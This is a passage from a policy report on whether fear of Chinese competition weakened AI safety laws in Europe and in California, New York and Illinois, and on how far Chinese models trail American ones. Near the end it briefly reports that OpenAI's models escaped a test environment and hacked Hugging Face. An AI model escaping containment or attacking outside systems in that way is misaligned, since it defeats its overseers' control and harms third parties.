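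Even people who dislike regulation often had rules other than the AI Act in mind. *Draghi's Dilemma* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of market-liberal think tanks, compares the barriers created by differing national rules to a tariff of 45 per cent on goods and 110 per cent on services. Economists usually infer such figures from how little countries trade with each other, so the figures may partly reflect language and habit. EPICENTER wanted the EU to replace directives, which each country writes into its own law, with regulations that apply directly everywhere. The Centre for European Reform also saw common rules as a way to end the patchwork of national ones, but expected governments to resist giving up power. The AI Act is already a directly applicable regulation, so Europe had the single law for AI models that many American companies wanted from Congress.

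The timing also makes it hard to blame the AI Act for the existing gap. Mallia, writing on behalf of European employers in *Draghi's report charts the path forward*, said the gap in output between the EU and the United States grew from just over 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. The Act was not yet law in any of those years. In 2024, European developers produced three large models and American developers produced 40, but the Act's duties on models had not yet begun.

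Supporters of simplification can answer that companies knew about the Act from 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and may have held back in advance. Extra legal costs are also a heavier burden for a developer short of capital than for OpenAI. Both points are reasonable, and they justify special treatment for small companies, which the 2026 amendment extends to somewhat larger ones. But they do not show that the Act was a major cause of Europe's position, and cutting it would not give Mistral cheaper electricity or more chips.

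### Europe in late 2026

The Commission's larger package of changes to EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and data sharing was still going through the legislature in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). In November, EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI. *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, wanted them to discuss competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation.

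EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China in AI. The agenda included funding, red tape and safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, took part.

EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the leaders stressed Europe's reliance on outside suppliers of computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. In cloud services, at least, those suppliers are mostly American, since Draghi had found that three American companies held more than 65 per cent of the European market. Depending on a supplier is a different problem from losing an AI race. A lighter AI Act would do little to reduce that dependence, and might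 even make it easier for American companies to sell in Europe.

The meeting's proposals were mainly about money. Von der Leyen expected seven gigafactories to attract around €30 billion and thought Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological ambitions, according to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. But the gigafactories had not properly started because, as Stanciuc reported, member states were fighting over how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget to spend on competitiveness.

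Costa also defended supervision. "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed," he said after the meeting. The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

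## Did the argument weigh more against liability and licensing than against transparency?

The European Union withdrew its AI liability directive but kept its transparency duties for frontier developers. Similarly, in the United States, Congress passed no licensing law and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but California, New York and Illinois enacted laws based on transparency between September 2025 and July 2026. The China argument was most prominent in those months, and opponents also used it against some of the transparency bills. So transparency rules clearly fared better than liability and licensing rules, but it is much less clear that the China argument explains the difference.

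### California's expert report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group that Newsom set up after his veto. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, while the US Senate was considering the moratorium on state AI laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the report at length.

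The experts wanted developers to publish their models' risks and what they were doing to address them. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, independent evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers. They cited the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies also know more than anyone else about their products' dangers, and the experts thought disclosure would let governments supervise the companies "without stifling innovation".

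Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and transparency duties are a way to collect that evidence. A legislature therefore has a reason to start with transparency whether or not it worries about competition with China.

The experts mentioned China when arguing that a law should cover more companies. They cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small developers can build influential and potentially risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek".

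### SB 53

Scott Wiener used parts of the report in SB 53. The law has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report of basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt.

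A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must cover outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer must summarize its risk assessments in each new model's report. It must also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries for models it uses internally, normally every three months.

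Larkspur, the fictional company with revenue of $6 billion, would belong to this second tier. It would have to follow its own framework but could rewrite it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could release its model on 1 March and publish the report the same day.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus expensive fine-tuning | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
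| Safety policy | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release forbidden | No ban on release |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Protection against theft | Required | Developer must describe and follow its own measures |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
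| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of computing costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors |
| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

If Larkspur had spent $500 million on computing power, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's large penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows penalties for failing to publish a document. CalChamber and two technology groups complained that a company might pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error".

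SB 53 also became milder during 2025. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and applied its main duties to developers with revenue above $100 million. It would also have made developers publish their risk assessments of internal models.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53 on 29 September. He had complained that SB 1047 gave "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test, so by that reasoning it should have worried him more. But it followed his own experts' advice and required much less of companies. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes his signing statement, in which he called the law a blueprint for other states.

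### Who raised China against SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also thought that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic thus used competition as an argument for regulation, although it was writing about rival companies and did not mention China.

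OpenAI did mention China in its 11 August request to Newsom, Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors with "inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

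But Lehane's proposed solution weakens his warning. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code, which by his own account contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If OpenAI could accept those requirements from the EU, it presumably did not think they would make the US lose the race to China. It objected to having to meet two versions of them. SB 53 partly addressed that objection by letting the state recognize equivalent federal rules.

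Elsewhere in the letter, Lehane also warned about a "liability regime" that might push small developers out of California, but he did not connect it to China.

Ten days later the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Assembly's appropriations committee to reject the bill. BSA's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) called audits premature because auditors had no agreed standards to apply. BSA objected almost as strongly to incident reports, which it thought would distract companies from dealing with the incident. It also feared that the bill would stifle frontier development in California "even as those models continue to be developed elsewhere", but did not specify where.

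The bill no longer required audits when it returned to the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records unusually mild opposition. CalChamber's witness said she would "keep it very brief", thanked Wiener and referred members to her group's letter. The other opponents agreed with her.

Nobody at the hearing named China, though two members came close. Diane Dixon, the vice-chair, asked about "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" whose revenue might be too low for the bill's main duties to apply. Joe Patterson asked how the bill would reach people who did no business in California. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone who did business in the state, so it put no Californian company at a disadvantage. He conceded that somebody could "go rogue", and he described the bill as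 "very light touch". The committee passed it 12 to 1, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

CalChamber and its two allies did mention a Chinese company in their letter. They repeated the experts' remark about DeepSeek to argue that whether the law applied should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's revenue. This was an argument for covering more developers, whereas OpenAI had cited Chinese companies as a reason to ask less of American ones. Even without the revenue test, the law might not have covered DeepSeek, because a model also had to exceed the computing threshold.

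While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that it would weaken American leadership by driving investment to "states or countries" with lighter rules. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* also quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as saying "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country". He objected to who made the rules, so a federal transparency law would have met his objection.

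### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that it was mainly a transparency bill, which required developers to publish a safety policy and report incidents. But it also barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

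An earlier version had also required annual outside audits. Accounts differ on whether the bill that legislators passed still required them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that it did, but IAPP's summary of the original terms mentions only annual safety reviews. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version did not require audits.

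Most of the opposition letters were about liability and anything that might delay a release. R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), sent in May, has the most signatories, with eight organizations and one individual. They objected to audits, to responsibility for other people's misuse, and to the possibility that a developer might need "affirmative approval" before releasing a model. That last fear was exaggerated, at least for the bill that passed, because the decision to release depended on the developer's own tests. The signatories warned about New York's position in technology and did not name China.

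CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, mainly because it would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models. A network of start-ups and investors backed by Andreessen Horowitz told legislators that the bill threatened New York's leadership "as a hub for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Some of the network's advertisements warned of thousands of lost jobs. The network chose these local themes even though Andreessen Horowitz had made the fullest use of the China argument against SB 1047.

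Other opponents attacked the transparency duties directly. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, called the published safety policy "layers of busy work". NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that requiring companies to describe potential harms was compelled speech and might be unconstitutional. It also warned of "ceding American leadership" and damage to national security (Hedger, 2025, *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*). It attributed these risks to legal uncertainty and "exacting and vague" compliance rules, a description that covers nearly everything in the bill.

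The plainest warning about China came in November 2025 from Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz also backs. In a statement republished by Newsio (2025), the fund called the bill an example of state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China". The bill still included the ban on unsafe releases and the larger penalties at the time.

### What changed before signature

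In New York, a governor can negotiate amendments to a bill that has already passed. Hochul proposed replacing the text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back some of what she removed. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident they knew or reasonably believed had happened, and would have to describe their safety measures in more detail. A new state office would supervise them.

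The ban on unsafe releases disappeared, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. A $500 million revenue test replaced the test based on computing costs. This change exempted start-ups that spend heavily on training but sell little. It also exempted some Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out.

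If fear of Chinese competition had shaped the amendments, they would probably have been written to cover more Chinese companies. The change may matter little, because New York would have struggled to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. But it made the law weigh more heavily on American companies than on Chinese ones, the same imbalance OpenAI had complained about in California.

Hochul said in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). NetChoice had also complained that it was vague. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The legislature then passed the agreed amendments, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act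 Amendments S8828 2026*.

The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was much friendlier to the RAISE Act once Hochul had signed it. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the network's director said that its members "ultimately share the intent" of improving transparency. She thanked Hochul for the amendments, and her one remaining complaint was about the growing patchwork of state laws.

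Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost his primary for Congress in June 2026. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act, so the result was hardly a rejection of it.

### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Like the other two laws, it makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and like California's, it protects employees who report dangers. It also gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. Its penalties match New York's.

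From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. The auditor tests a company against the company's own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Larkspur could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework. The audit does not have to happen before a release, so it would cost Larkspur money without delaying its model.

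OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. Particle News reported that trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and open-source work, and that the Chamber of Progress asked legislators to oppose it. The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

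It is less clear how much anyone used the China argument against SB 315. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and it often justified that position by citing the race with China. If Illinois legislators heard this argument from the administration, it changed very few votes. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed such a law themselves but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

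### The four kinds of rule compared

| Kind of rule | Where opponents cited China | What they tied it to | What became of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The Senate hearing of May 2025 | Approval before release | No licensing law |
| Liability | SB 1047; OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 | Mostly new burdens in general, or state rules | SB 1047 vetoed; no duty of care in SB 53 |
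| Third-party audits | Only in wider attacks on bills that included them | Nothing specific to audits | Cut from SB 53 and RAISE; enacted in Illinois |
| Transparency duties | OpenAI's letter to Newsom; Leading the Future on RAISE; Trump on state AI laws | Conflicting state rules | Enacted in all three states |

Licensing is the only kind of rule that opponents clearly singled out when arguing from competition with China. This happened in Ted Cruz's exchange with Sam Altman about requiring approval before release. The claim that rules slow companies down fits a licence much better than a report that a company can publish on the day of release.

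The letters' longest complaints were also about liability, audits and restrictions on release. Some opponents, including Zoe Lofgren in 2024 and the American Innovators Network, spoke favorably of disclosure. OpenAI and Leading the Future did warn about China while opposing bills that consisted mostly of transparency duties, but SB 53 still contained audits when OpenAI wrote, and RAISE still contained the ban on unsafe releases when Leading the Future made its statement. Objections were milder after those parts were removed.

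Politicians in Washington, however, cited competition with China against state AI laws without distinguishing liability and licensing from transparency. The ten-year moratorium would have suspended laws like SB 53 as well as laws like SB 1047, and Trump was still making the argument in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* cited competition with China against inconsistent state laws in general, including laws on privacy and discrimination.

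The companies' objections also changed with the bills. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the industry had complained loudly about liability in SB 1047, then raised new objections when SB 53 left it out. Some opponents might have disliked any state rule and chosen whichever objection fitted the bill. Or lobbyists might only have been responding to what each bill contained.

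The China argument probably weighed more against licensing than against transparency. The evidence is weaker for liability, because Andreessen Horowitz used China to argue against SB 1047 as a whole, and Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed the bill. The argument explains least about audit requirements, which two states dropped even though opponents hardly connected them to China.

There are very few cases to judge from. No licensing bill for frontier models reached a vote in Congress, and of the liability bills discussed here, only California's reached a governor. The drafters of the three transparency laws copied from each other, so the laws are not three independent tests. The letters show what people said, but legislators may have acted for reasons that nobody wrote down, and a governor does not have to explain which letters she believed. Influence is hard to trace even for federal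 regulators, who must consider public comments, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper examined 2,664 comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length.

### Other explanations

The timing counts against a large role for the China argument. SB 1047 failed in 2024, before DeepSeek released its reasoning model, Trump returned to office and the campaign to override state laws began. The transparency laws passed after all three. If the China argument had been strong enough to stop any binding rule, such rules should have been harder to pass in 2025 than in 2024. The argument could still have stopped a second bill like SB 1047 in 2025, but no such bill reached Newsom that year.

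The level of government matters too. The licensing proposals were federal, and Congress has not passed a transparency law for frontier developers either. At the September hearing, Wiener said Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law". The three laws that passed came from states with Democratic governors, who had less reason to follow Trump's policy. Even so, a licensing bill seems unlikely to have done better in Albany than in Washington.

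Cost is a better explanation. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the burden of SB 53 and RAISE at roughly 1 per cent of training costs, based on conversations with people at AI companies. That figure is a guess, but SB 53 mostly required developers to publish documents that many of them already wrote. A cheap rule is also unlikely to slow developers much, which weakens the China argument. A legislator who voted for transparency because it was cheap may therefore have been responding to the worry about China without mentioning it.

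The narrower scope of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also helped. Their main duties applied only to companies earning more than $500 million, which gave start-ups and their investors less to fear, as the American Innovators Network said when it thanked Hochul. But SB 1047 already covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and the start-up lobby still fought it hard, partly over liability and the effect on open-weight models. A revenue test alone would probably not have saved SB 1047.

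Europe also chose transparency rules over liability rules, although competition with China played only a small part there. Legislators in both Europe and the United States seem to find disclosure easier to agree on than liability, even without the argument about China.

Support from the companies may explain more than any of these, and audits are the best example. California removed audits from SB 53 in 2025 after OpenAI's trade association and others asked it to. Illinois enacted them ten months later with OpenAI's support. The China argument was still in use, since Trump had called off his executive order on frontier models in May 2026 to protect the American lead. The two audit requirements were also similar, each an outside check on compliance. The main change was that the largest developers had become more willing to accept audits. They may have been partly resigned to them, because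 by then they had to obey California's law and prepare for New York's.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 and asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The month before, its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and to require stronger cybersecurity. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

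A year earlier, Lehane had told Newsom that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies. Now OpenAI was asking one state for a rule that it said could slow research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rule might protect the public and also OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find it harder to pay for. Both motives are plausible, and in either case OpenAI judged the rule worth the possible delay.

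## How close is China, and what has moved the gap?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch bases these estimates on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score. By that score, every model at the frontier during this period was American.

### Model capability

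DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, was about eight months behind the American frontier by two estimates. It scored 144.6, while the best American model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 9.4-point difference equals about eight months. The first American model with a similar score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.0 in March 2025, which also gives a gap of about eight months.

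The methods do not always agree this closely, because developers release models months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one above or below it makes the gap look too long or too short. The scores are also uncertain, and DeepSeek's could be anywhere from 141 to 147, a range equivalent to about five months of progress.

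Most estimates from 2026 put China four to eight months behind. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in July. GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company released on 16 June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

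Part of that narrowing may come from faster progress in America. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, eight points would have been nearly seven months. If the frontier is now moving faster, the lag in months can shrink without Chinese models getting any closer in ability. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not China with America, but GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out.

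Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, then released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that it scored 57 on a broader index from Artificial Analysis, just behind the same two models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the release had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind.

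Government tests were less favorable to Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Models also tried to exploit 41 flaws in a browser engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only one skill, but TheZvi's *On Kimi K3* also judged the model weaker in practice than its benchmark scores suggested, and noted that its preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

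The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models illustrate.

| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing problems in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
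| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models scored close to the maximum on the maths test, so it barely distinguished them. GPT-5.5's widest lead was on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Developers cannot train on its questions, by accident or on purpose, as they can with a public test. But outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls.

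The percentages in headlines are therefore poor evidence of how long the lead is. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index had found in its 2025 edition that a gap had fallen from nine points to two in thirteen months, and its 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026). By one kind of measure, China had been close to parity for over a year while Britain's institute was still finding a lag of six to ten months.

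Chinese models seem to have been four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, though already level at some kinds of coding. Developers in both countries have released newer models since. These measures exclude unreleased models, so a licensing rule that delayed each American release by 90 days would shorten the measured lag by about three months, even if it never slowed American research.

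### Computing power

America's lead looks much larger in chips than in models. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. The measured lag in models was shorter, so either the estimate overstates the lead that extra computing power gives or Chinese developers make up some of the difference in other ways. The blog's explanation is that each country quickly learns or steals the other's technical advances.

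The estimate is a year old, and the total is hard to measure. Official sales figures omit smuggled chips, and a count of the chips inside China omits chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A national total also includes chips that run models for customers, so it does not show how many chips any one laboratory can use for training.

### Adoption

Brad Smith of Microsoft told senators that worldwide adoption would decide the race. China does better on this measure because its leading developers let anyone download their models. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models had about 17 per cent of the previous year's downloads of open models, just ahead of American models at about 16 per cent.

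Downloads are a weak measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while another's software may download the same file every day. The count also leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT, which nobody can download, so it understates the use of American models.

The gap looks very different when measured by revenue. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although it had doubled every year since 2022. That is less than a quarter of the $500 million threshold for the main duties of California's SB 53. Chinese developers do compete on price. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8. But the saving varies by task. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with a cheap American model on seven tests, DeepSeek ranged from 53 per cent less expensive to 41 per cent more expensive.

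Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will compete mainly by using slightly weaker models in factories, robots and drones. If that is right, rules on frontier developers have little effect on this part of the race. Laws on AI users, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions, could matter more because they add paperwork for every hospital or small business that adopts a system.

### Chips, smuggling and export controls

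The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for chips worldwide. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls further by deciding to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

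Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

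A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten had described Singapore and Malaysia as the main smuggling routes. It suggested that Chinese developers trained mostly on smuggled chips and chips stockpiled before the controls. The bureau had only about $50 million a year to stop the smuggling. House Democrats are now seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

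The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports three of its scenarios:

- With no smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China.
- If smuggling continued at its usual rate, America would add ten times as much.
- If Washington also allowed sales of the advanced chip then under discussion, the American advantage would fall to about two to one.

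In another scenario, with very large exports, China would add more than the United States. These ratios compare yearly additions, not what each country already owns. They also depend on a guess about smuggling, which nobody can observe directly. If American additions are the same in the first two scenarios, smuggled chips would make up about two-thirds of what China adds. The projection predates Trump's decision on the H200, so it does not forecast that decision's effects.

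If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years and each doubling counts equally, a twofold advantage would give a lead of only about four to seven months. This calculation is crude, but it shows why people who worry about China care so much about chip sales.

The November rule may offer a more direct test. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but the rule could push it into 2027. Both would add months to c, the term used earlier for the delay to Chinese developers. However, these forecasts come from unnamed people, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies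 have 90 days to get a licence.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had since spread from such experiments into industry.

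In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is legal in itself and common among developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

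A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side had an interest in its answer. The best evidence so far may be the delay of GLM-5.5, which one of The Business Times' sources attributed partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. So distillation seems to matter a good deal, but it doesn't seem to be the only reason the gap has narrowed.

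If the official is right, the asymmetry premise is weaker, because a rule that delayed American models would also delay the Chinese developers who learn from them. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Talent and published research

The effect of talent and open research on the gap is harder to estimate in months. China produced 41 per cent of the most prominent AI papers, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's index. American developers can read those papers and study DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models, so ideas now travel in both directions. But America still produced more notable models, 50 to China's 30, so China's large share of prominent papers has not been enough to put it ahead.

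### Has a safety rule moved the gap?

None of the explanations above involves an AI safety law. The large fall in Stanford's measure came before any American state enacted a law on frontier models. The narrowing that Britain's institute found overlaps with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, but that law does not make developers wait before releasing a model.

The measurements are too rough to rule out a small effect. If Epoch's score for a single model is uncertain by several months, nobody could use it to detect a two-week delay caused by a law. A six-month delay would be much easier to detect. The research delays that OpenAI complained about in August 2026 came from safeguards it had adopted itself.

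### The argument over selling chips

Critics of the China argument often accuse those who make it of inconsistency. Astral Codex Ten complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also want to sell advanced chips to China. Its main example is David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen export controls as a White House adviser. The blog considers the effect of laws such as SB 53 tiny compared with that of a fall in the US computing advantage from tenfold to twofold.

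Supporters of sales reply that if China can buy American chips, it has less reason to make its own and stays dependent on American technology. Some add that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 matches models about three times its size or more, which gives the second point some support, although this is the company's own claim. Others fear that too large an American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its top priority.

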